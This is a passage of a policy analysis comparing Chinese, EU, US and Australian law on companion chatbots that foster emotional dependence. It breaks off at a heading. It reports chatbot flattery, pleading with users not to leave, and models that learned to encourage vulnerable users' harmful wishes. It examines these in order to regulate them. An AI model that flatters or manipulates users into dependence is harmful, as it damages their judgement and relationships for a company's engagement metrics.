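Fraser and colleagues compare SB 243 and a similar New York law with Australia's online safety code and OpenAI's own policies. They make the more basic criticism that age gates and content filters, which they call "locks and blocks", are necessary but insufficient. A filter can catch a message that encourages suicide, but dependence grows over months of conversations in which no single message looks dangerous. They also think notices telling users they are talking to software will not be enough.

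They compare the harm to pollution. The company collects the revenue and the data from long and intimate use, while users, families and public services bear the costs. SB 243 changes these rewards only through the threat of a lawsuit, and Fraser and colleagues point out that lawsuits take victims' time and money and cause them distress.

This criticism fits SB 243 better than the two newer laws, which the paper does not examine. The newer laws' clauses on isolation, guilt and returning for comfort do regulate the relationship between user and chatbot, but only for minors, and they do not regulate the company's revenue. Fraser and colleagues would object to covering only minors, since they think vulnerability depends on a person's situation, such as grief or illness, as well as on age.

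Their remedy is a general duty of care, under which companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, and could not comply just by following a checklist. The requirement to act in users' best interests resembles the duty of loyalty and is just as vague. Fraser and colleagues also concede that companies will press for certainty, and that similar pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of specific rules.

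In the meantime, they prefer Australia's model, in which industry drafts a code and a regulator approves and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. (Ciriello holds an honorary advisory role with that regulator, which the paper discloses.) The Australian code requires annual compliance reports and a complaints system, so enforcement does not depend on teenagers bringing lawsuits. But it contains few rules about relationships, and adding Washington's list would fill that gap well.

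### Approval and recall

Bernstein (2026) proposes treating companion chatbots as a public health problem in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has working safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Companies would also have to report harm, and a regulator could recall chatbots already on the market until their makers fixed them. Bernstein argues that proposals to ban companions for minors amount to recalls, because a redesigned product could return to the market.

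Like Akerlof and Shiller, she thinks restraint by a single company fails under competition, so she wants a minimum standard that binds every company. State laws set such a standard only within each state, and their rules on engagement techniques protect only minors.

A recall can eliminate all of a product's revenue, not just the extra profit from one tactic. The hypothetical advertising business earns $120 per user with the clingier bot and $100 with the ordinary one. The ordinary bot is the better investment if there is more than a one-in-six chance that a regulator will withdraw the clingier bot before it earns anything. Bernstein also suggests that recalls could work like remote software updates for cars, without removing the product. That would be quicker, and kinder to users who are attached to the bot, but a company that only has to switch off a feature keeps the money it has already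 earned from it. Such a recall would need to come with a fine or repayment to deter manipulation.

Requiring approval before launch raises a different problem, the difficulty of proof. JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, so whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose. Bernstein would place that burden on the companies, as drug law does. This is reasonable for a product sold to children as a friend, but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that changes every few weeks, because the model would be replaced before a trial long enough to detect lost friendships could finish.

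## China's rules for AI that imitates human companionship

China's rules for companion chatbots cover adults as well as minors, and one clause restricts what a company may aim for, whatever tactics it uses. Oregon and Washington name particular tactics and protect only minors from them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version, the Interim Measures, with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

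### From draft to final text

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate human personality and interact emotionally | Only those offering continuing emotional interaction; study aids, work assistants and similar tools are otherwise exempt |
| Forbidden aims | "Design goals" | "Service goals" |
| Flattery | No explicit rule | No excessive pandering that induces dependence and damages real relationships |
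| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time, every two hours |
| A user who asks to leave | Stop promptly, don't obstruct | The same, and don't prolong the conversation to keep her |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other companions under 14 |
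| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The change on training data matters most for incentives. Separate consent means that the user agrees to that particular use of her data, not just to the general terms. Chai trained its scoring model on whether users sent another message. A record of that is arguably interaction data, so the draft would have required consent to use it. The final text requires consent only for sensitive information, which Chinese privacy law defines to include health, finances and anything about a child under 14. An adult's message count is none of these, so a company may be free to train on how long a user kept talking even if it needs her consent to train on what she says about her illness.

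The rule on leaving became stricter. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. This seems to cover "I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people longest in the farewell experiments. Oregon's goodbye clause probably misses that reply. A company could still argue that "I'm off to bed" is small talk and not a request to leave.

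The reminder is weak by comparison. A user who matched Character.AI's average of 93 minutes a day would never see it.

### Goals, messages and features

Article 10 prohibits companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Suppose a company wants lonely users to return every night. A regulator who checks messages will find nothing wrong with "I'm always here for you". If the law bans streaks, the company can replace them with bedtime stories that break off at the crucial moment. Because Article 10 restricts goals, it covers both the streaks and the stories if the company adopted them to make users dependent.

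Chen Zihan's Legal Daily essay *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this approach. Messages that each comply with the rules can still add up to emotional manipulation, so regulation has to address the product's design and the service's goals. These correspond to the business metric in the sequence from revenue to harm.

Article 10 also requires no proof of injury, so a regulator could use its clause on goals before anyone is hurt. Article 8 bans pandering and emotional manipulation directly, but as worded it seems to require damage to the user's relationships or legal rights.

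The switch from "design goals" to "service goals" could help or hinder the regulator. "Service goals" more clearly covers decisions a company makes after building its model, such as which version to release or which notifications to send. But the final text also replaces "design" with "deployment" in its general safety duties, so companies could argue that the early stages of development matter less.

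### What would prove a goal

A company will write that it wants retention, as Chai did, and say that people return because they enjoy the product. It will rarely write that it wants dependent users. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion, with these invented results.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users still active after 30 days | 40% | 43% |
| Users showing signs of dependence | 3% | 6% |
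| Average rating for helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The company releases version B. Its messages may all look innocent, but in the test, dependence doubled while users found the product no more helpful. This doesn't prove that the company wanted dependence, because it may have looked only at the first row. The case is much stronger if an employee pointed out the second row before the release, if managers' bonuses depended on the first row, or if the company made the same choice again at the next update.

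A regulator would therefore need the company's internal targets, the formula it trains the model to maximise, the results for rejected versions and the reasons for each release. The Measures help a little by requiring a company to alert users when it finds signs of excessive dependence. A company that takes this duty seriously will have the numbers for the second row, but one that doesn't look hard will find few signs. Safety assessments must also cover how long people use the service.

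However, the list of what an assessment must cover doesn't mention targets, training rewards or comparisons between versions. The draft would have made companies report on how they carried out Articles 8 to 20, which included the clause on goals. The final list drops that requirement. Inspectors can still visit a company, which has to cooperate, but what they find depends largely on what they ask for.

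Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, comes closest to offering a test. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026), Yao argues that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a company has done its duty, and that one must also ask whether the design encourages continued interaction and deepens dependence, and whether the company acts effectively on the risks it finds. This test is workable because it relies on the design's effects and the company's response to risks. But it makes the clause closer to a design duty, and a company could fail the test without having had a forbidden goal.

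### Assessments, app stores and penalties

A company must assess its service and report to the provincial regulator when it launches a companion, adds companion functions or significantly changes the service through new technology. It must also do so when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This lets the regulator cut off a small developer's new customers without first finding the developer.

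Where no other law sets a penalty, the regulator starts with a warning and an order to correct the fault, and it can stop the company from registering new users. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the regulator orders it to suspend the service and may add a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if someone's life or health has suffered.

These fines are trivial. The hypothetical advertising business earns an extra $20 per user from a clingier bot, so the extra income from 1,500 users would cover the largest fine. Suspension is a far greater threat. With 100,000 users, the clingier bot brings in $2 million more than the ordinary one over the whole time they stay. But the company earns $12 per user per month, so it would lose that much in less than two months of suspension.

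### How companies responded

The largest companies acted before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would withdraw the "agents" in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July. These agents were characters with a set personality, many of them made by users, and Doubao's could speak in a cloned voice. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the decision to the Measures, though Doubao's notice mentioned only "product adjustments". Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June.

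In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (Song and Wen, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in Nandu N Video's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that an agent built as a tool can become a companion once it remembers a user's feelings, and that the platforms had too many user-made agents to check one by one.

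Giving up agents probably also cost Doubao little money. It had started charging for some features in late June, mainly for office work, so its revenue plans didn't depend on AI companions. Specialised companion apps have no such alternative. Now that their large free competitors have left, users who are still attached to AI characters may move to these apps, which earn money from that attachment.

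Several of those apps tightened their age checks. MoMood closed temporarily in May, and by mid-July it offered users who said they were under 18 only English practice and emotional counselling. Some platforms lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Sales practices aimed at adults have changed less. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (Cheng Liang, 2026) describes a complaint from a user who had bought unlimited chat with an "AI girlfriend" and then had to upgrade to a more expensive plan to get it.

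The withdrawals hurt some users. For *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), China Newsweek interviewed a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in June. She built an agent with his voice and their shared memories. Four days after finishing it, she learned that Doubao would remove it, and she felt she had lost him again. The Measures require companies to announce a closure in advance, but don't require them to help attached users through it.

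### Early enforcement

Regulators' first actions concerned sexual content and the protection of minors. In May, after Nandu exposed several companion apps, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had one of them, EchoMe, taken down for changes. It was still unavailable in late July. Tian Feng, a commentator quoted by Nandu N Video, says Shanghai's regulator removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules.

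On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, according to *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026). Its targets include AI apps with harmful characters. In the second stage, which bears more directly on the companies' revenue, inspectors will check whether modes for minors contain habit-forming features such as prompts to tip.

None of these actions tested the clause on service goals, and they didn't reach every obvious offender. After 15 July, Peng's team returned to the app Miaowu and found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl.

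### The case for the rules

Supporters expect the Measures to change what companies compete on. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Guo (2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*) that the Measures push companies away from pursuing maximum immersion and user "stickiness". An industry analyst similarly told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that higher compliance costs would make companies think less about traffic and more about the product.

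Much of this praise appeared in state media, which seldom criticize government policy. But the concern has some basis. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. A national rule also binds all competitors at once, as Bernstein's minimum standard would.

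*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft with the laws of New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws let users decide how close to get to an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach starts from users' vulnerability and requires companies to build social values into the product. Her account fairly describes California's SB 243, and the focus on vulnerability explains why China's rules cover adults. A critic might object that an adult who knowingly prefers her AI companion to her neighbours may not want the state to correct her.

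### Vagueness, discretion and censorship

Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. The final text is narrower but still vague. Zhang Linghan told Nandu that there is no measurable standard for when a chatbot "induces" addiction or when a user's distress requires intervention. Xue Jun doubts that people agree on what counts as emotional interaction, and points out that private one-to-one chats are hard to supervise.

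The boundary between companions and tools is also uncertain. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, asks whether rules for one type of service can work when general-purpose chatbots also cause dependence. On Zhang Ying's reading, the Measures apply to services whose core purpose is to create an emotional relationship. Doubao's ordinary chatbot would then be exempt even if a user confided in it every night. Zhang Linghan emphasizes whether the emotional interaction continues over time, so the rules might cover that user's conversations.

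Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the definitions and propose separate duties for companies that provide a companion directly and those that do so indirectly. They want the law to consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection. For example, an adult in deep grief may need more protection than a cheerful 17-year-old.

The vague rules give officials wide discretion. A provincial regulator can demand an assessment by giving notice, and officials can summon a company's head over any "relatively large" safety risk. The withdrawal of the agents shows how strongly this can deter companies, but the uncertainty deters them from offering harmless companions as much as manipulative ones. Users get a complaints procedure but no right to sue under the Measures.

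The most serious objection is censorship. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the official term for unwelcome accounts of the past) or violates "core socialist values". Training data must also conform to those values. The same regulator enforces all these rules, using the same inspections and power to suspend a service, and companies must keep logs. A woman who has lost her job and blames the government may be confiding, under her real name, in a companion that is not allowed to agree with her.

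The clauses on goals, exits and training data do not depend on these political controls, so a legislature elsewhere could adopt the clauses without the controls. In China, a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator has to comply with both, and it may find a forbidden political reply much easier to detect than a forbidden goal.

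## What existing European law reaches

Several European laws in force restrict manipulation by AI products, though European law has no equivalent of the Chinese clause on service goals. These laws differ in what a regulator has to prove and which products they cover.

Suppose a company offers a free chatbot throughout the European Union. Every month it tests several versions on some of its users and releases the one that brings the most users back. Users like praise, so each release flatters them slightly more than the last, although nobody at the company asked for flattery. After a year, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister asks the chatbot who was right. It tells her that she was, as it has every evening for weeks, and she breaks off contact with her sister.

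### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers manipulation, and a case has to meet all of its conditions. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists these conditions in the same order as the 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*.

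First, someone must put the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The company has done this. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not apply to development before release, including training. A company may therefore train a model to maximise return visits, and the ban applies only once people can use the result. Real-world tests are not exempt, so the Act probably covers the monthly trials on users.

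The system must also use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The flattery is not subliminal in the usual sense, because the woman reads every word, even if she doesn't notice its effect over several weeks. It is also hard to call deceptive, because "You were right" is an opinion. The case against the company therefore depends on whether the flattery is purposefully manipulative.

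The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are useful evidence because a chatbot that endorsed people's actions left them less willing to make amends. But those results are averages, and the woman might have broken with her sister anyway.

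Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, which fits the case of a chatbot that flatters someone every evening. An estrangement might be serious enough, and a decision to stop taking medicine would be a stronger case, but a wasted evening would not qualify. Because likely harm is enough, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed, but it still needs evidence, which European medical device law makes harder to collect. Goutbeek points out that researchers who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to treat it as a medical device and get the required approvals, while the same patients can use it freely at home.

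The harm condition also limits the ban's effect on the company's incentives. The company profits when the woman comes back each evening, but the ban applies only if she or someone else is seriously harmed. As with liability for injuries, the company could greatly reduce its legal risk by filtering the most dangerous conversations while still flattering users in all the others.

### Does a regulator have to prove intent?

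Purposeful manipulation is less difficult to prove under the AI Act than Goutbeek suggests. Goutbeek argues that it requires proof of intent, which is difficult to show when an AI system's manipulative behaviour emerges from training. But a distorting effect on people's behaviour is enough to meet the Act's distortion condition, and under its preamble a company need not have intended the harm.

His argument rests only on the word "purposefully", which describes the technique. The Commission's guidelines apply the word both to techniques designed to undermine people's free choice and to those that "objectively aim" to do so. That reading depends more on how the system works than on what its engineers intended. It could cover the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which learned to pick out receptive users and encourage their harmful wishes without being told to. However, the guidelines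 do not bind the courts, and a company would certainly argue for a narrower reading.

The company's knowledge also changes over the year. In January it may not realise that the winning version won by flattering people. If a tester reports this in March and the company still releases the most flattering version in April, the flattery looks purposeful even on a narrow reading. Avoiding the search for flattery does not protect a company either. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to build in safeguards and to prevent and mitigate harmful behaviour.

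Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with the objective or the effect of distorting their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. It omits the word "purposefully", so if the flattered user were 14, a regulator could use this clause and avoid most of the argument about intent. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot exploited her age rather than treating her like everyone else. The preamble's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Loneliness is hard to fit alongside these, so a lonely adult would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

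### Manipulation as a risk of the largest models

The AI Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks on a large scale. A code of practice sets out how they can comply. One of the four systemic risks it names is harmful manipulation, which includes influencing people over many turns of a conversation in ways they cannot reasonably detect.

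These duties require a developer to evaluate its model before release, so they cover the development stage that Article 5 leaves out. In principle, the company in the example would have to consider how its monthly selection affects the model.

The code is poorly suited to regulating flattery. It mainly addresses strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Goutbeek notes that the code focuses on people who use AI to persuade others, and wants the Commission to clarify that it also covers a chatbot that persuades its own user. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Politico that the Commission's guidance gives fundamental rights less attention than "so-called existential risks", according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

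The duties also depend on the model's size. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but people can become attached to smaller models too. Goutbeek points out that older, less capable models inspired intense attachment. A companion app that runs on a small model could escape these duties completely while using the methods that Chai described in 2023.

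### Dark patterns and the exceptions to Article 25

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or organise other people's content, such as social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of intent or significant harm, so it looks like a better tool than the AI Act.

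Article 25 of the Digital Services Act does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. If a platform hides its cancellation button, the directive applies because this is a commercial practice aimed at consumers. If the platform nags users to let it use their data, the GDPR applies. Article 25 covers only what remains, such as a confusing form for reporting illegal posts. Most of the tricks that earn a company money fall under the exceptions.

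The article also applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and show it to the public. A chatbot that writes its own replies does not fit this definition well. Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, fits it better than Replika does.

### Does the DSA cover a conversation with ChatGPT?

The DSA's strongest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks from the design or use of their services, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the design of their services. The preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

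On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU are those who use ChatGPT's search function. The total number of EU users is higher.

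It is unsettled whether the duties extend to ordinary conversation. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and says it will be able to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision doesn't appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks.

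By contrast, The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes the conversations as largely outside the DSA. In its example, a request for a list of candidates in a local election falls under the DSA, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules cover emotional dependency and addictive design. The Next Web had not seen the full text of the decision, which the Commission had not yet published.

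Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading is plausible, since one model writes both kinds of answer and the same training makes it flatter people in both. But their argument is untested, and OpenAI has good reason to contest it. The classification also determines which other rules apply.

| Rule in the DSA | Whom it binds | Effect of ChatGPT's designation |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulative interfaces (Article 25) | Online platforms | None |
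| No ads based on profiling with sensitive data (Article 26) | Online platforms | Probably none |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms and search engines | Applies to search, and perhaps to chat |
| Public record of advertisements (Article 39) | Very large platforms and search engines | Applies |
| Data for outside researchers (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Applies |

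The sensitive-data ban protects users of platforms, which leaves a significant gap for chatbots. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT за 200 дней набрал на рекламе $1 млрд*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. The GDPR still restricts the use of sensitive data.

The Commission had a reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. The law usually shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and The Next Web argues that the label would have let OpenAI claim the same protection for text its own model writes.

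If the risk duties cover conversation, they fit the example better than Article 5 does. The company would have to consider harm to well-being across all its users, so nobody would need to prove what caused one woman's estrangement. Large services must assess risks once a year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If a chatbot became slightly more flattering each month, each update could seem too minor to require an extra assessment, but the annual assessment should reveal the trend. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

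### The TikTok case

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to a Commission notice republished by IT-Online. The proceedings are the best available test of whether these duties can change a product that depends on engagement.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission, TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wants the company to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks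 and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The Commission issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors' accounts in July and on the "For You" feed on 6 November. The feed shows more of whatever a user watches, so someone who lingers on a few sad videos may end up with a long stream of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes a Commission official saying the investigation was "addressing a business model" built primarily on engagement.

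The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules to show that individually harmless videos can do damage through repetition. The same reasoning would apply to a flattering chatbot, whose replies are mostly harmless one at a time.

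TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how platforms can comply with the DSA and still pursue the legitimate aim of attracting users. The February findings partly answer this, because they concentrate on signs of compulsion, such as use at night, and on whether the safeguards work.

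By early December 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision or imposed a fine on any of these three points, so the proceedings have not yet forced TikTok to change its feed. The Commission had more success with a separate, narrower case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. It opened that case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the reward scheme from the EU. The scheme was new and easier to give up than the feed, which is the core of the product.

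Delay matters because the company keeps its revenue in the meantime. Suppose a platform earns €10 billion a year worldwide, €2 billion of it in the EU, and addictive features account for €200 million of the EU revenue. The largest possible fine is €600 million, equal to three years of revenue from those features. The TikTok investigation has lasted nearly that long. After a final decision, the Commission can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover until the company complies. That is about €1.4 million a day, while the features bring in about €0.5 million. The DSA can therefore make an addictive design unprofitable, but only once the Commission has finished its case.

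Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames the slow pace on the structure of the Digital Services Act (DSA). She works for Amnesty International, whose research on TikTok reached similar conclusions. The DSA relies on companies' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove that the companies' measures are inadequate, without clear standards for what would be adequate. She wants companies to have to prove that their designs are safe.

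The Commission has asked TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This remedy would affect TikTok's incentives more directly than a fine, because a video that holds people's attention against their wishes would no longer automatically spread. It would do less for chatbots. People can say when asked that they scroll for longer than they meant to, but those who enjoy a chatbot's flattery will ask for more of it. The user ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025 were also explicit signals.

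### Consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to almost any business that deals with consumers, including every chatbot company discussed here. It bans practices that mislead consumers or put aggressive pressure on them. A general clause also bans any practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. None of these bans requires proof that the company intended the distortion or that anyone suffered significant harm.

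The directive protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy a product, pay for it or keep it. The Commission's 2021 guidance includes decisions to keep using a free service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, the directive covers the woman's decision to return to the chatbot each evening, which the company profits from, but not her decision to stop speaking to her sister. The AI Act, by contrast, would treat the estrangement as the possible harm and the extra evenings as trivial.

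Some of the directive's provisions fit chatbots well. A company acts aggressively if it knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, and a companion chatbot that remembers a user's bereavement gives its maker knowledge of such a misfortune. The directive's list of banned practices includes telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is in jeopardy unless she buys. A companion that says it will be lost without a paid subscription makes much the same appeal, although the list does not mention software that pretends to suffer.

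Flattery is harder to bring under the test. No accepted standard exists for when a chatbot's praise falls short of professional diligence. The test also assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant, and a company could argue that such a person discounts a machine's compliments. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2024, when it accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The court did not presume that they do, so an authority would still need evidence from experiments or from the company's own tests.

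The penalties are also smaller. When national authorities act together against a cross-border infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. For the platform that earns €2 billion in the EU, 4% is €80 million, or less than five months' income from its addictive features. Many cases end with promises from the company instead of a fine. In November 2026, for example, the shopping site Temu agreed to change its commercial practices in the EU, according to Euronews' *Temu agrees to change commercial practices in EU, says Commission* (2026).

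In 2024 the Commission published a Fitness Check, a review of whether EU consumer laws work online. Goutbeek cites its estimate that illegal online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That is roughly €18 for each of about 450 million people, too little for most of them to complain about. The figure covers online commerce in general, so it doesn't measure how much chatbots cost consumers. A financial estimate also would not include the woman's lost contact with her sister.

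Weak rules or low fines could also produce €7.9 billion in losses, so the total alone does not prove that enforcement is slow or difficult, though Goutbeek treats it as proof. The Fitness Check's other main conclusion was that existing rules are not clear or effective enough against dark patterns and addictive design, which is why the Commission began work on a Digital Fairness Act.

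## The proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a law to protect minors online, on 17 September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Neither is in force. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments vote, can amend or reject them. As of 12 November, the Parliament and the Council had not taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) still described both texts as proposals on 1 December.

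The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which takes effect through 27 national laws, with a regulation that applies directly. The Commission's proposal keeps the directive's general clause and its bans on misleading and aggressive practices, which predate what the Commission calls "the data and attention economy". A new chapter adds nearly twenty specific duties for digital business. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the Act's title a misnomer because the older rules also cover ordinary shops.

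### Staying online as a commercial decision

The existing directive protects "transactional decisions", and Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is one of them. The Commission took this view in its 2021 guidance, which does not bind the courts. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024) argued that "hyper-engaging" dark patterns already meet the directive's test and are unlawful as aggressive practices. Article 3(3) would settle the first of these two claims.

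The change matters because a company can earn money from a free chatbot without selling its users anything. The woman who asked a flattering chatbot about her sister never made a purchase, but the company profited from her visits. Under Article 3(3), each return is a decision that the law protects, so a regulator could ask whether the company had distorted that decision without first finding a price or a contract. The regulator would still have to show that the flattery was unfair, because good novels also hold people's attention without being unfair.

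If staying on a service is a commercial decision, time that people lose to manipulation can count as a consumer loss. The Commission's impact assessment includes the value of this time in its estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). This is higher than the Fitness Check's minimum estimate of €7.9 billion for the yearly cost of harmful commercial practices online, presumably because the two estimates count different things.

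A saving of €13.7 billion is roughly €30 each for about 450 million people. Even if the whole saving were time, valued at an assumed €10 an hour, it would be three hours a year, or about 30 seconds a day. Heavy users might save far more than the average, but the estimate is not evidence that the act would transform how most people use their phones.

### Deceptive interfaces and the blacklist

Article 10 forbids companies from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but drops the exceptions that exempt most of the profitable tricks. Article 10 also applies to every business with an online interface, so Replika would have to comply even though it hardly fits the definition of an online platform.

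A blacklist would ban ten practices in all circumstances, so a regulator would only have to show that a company used one. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave the example of an online shop that falsely says it has only five items left.

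These bans fit some companion apps' behaviour better than others. A chatbot that begs a user to stay after each of three goodbyes is repeatedly trying to make the user reverse a decision. A chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" only once is probably not doing so, and a regulator would have to rely on the general ban in Article 10. The company might then argue that an interface consists of buttons and screens, not the words a model writes. That argument looks weak for a chatbot, since users operate it by conversation, but nobody has tested it.

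The Commission could add practices to the blacklist through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers the legislature gives it. This would help with tactics that companies can easily reword. If apps switched from pleading to saying "I want to say one more thing", the Commission could ban that too without waiting for a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how far the power can go, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

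### An off switch instead of off by default

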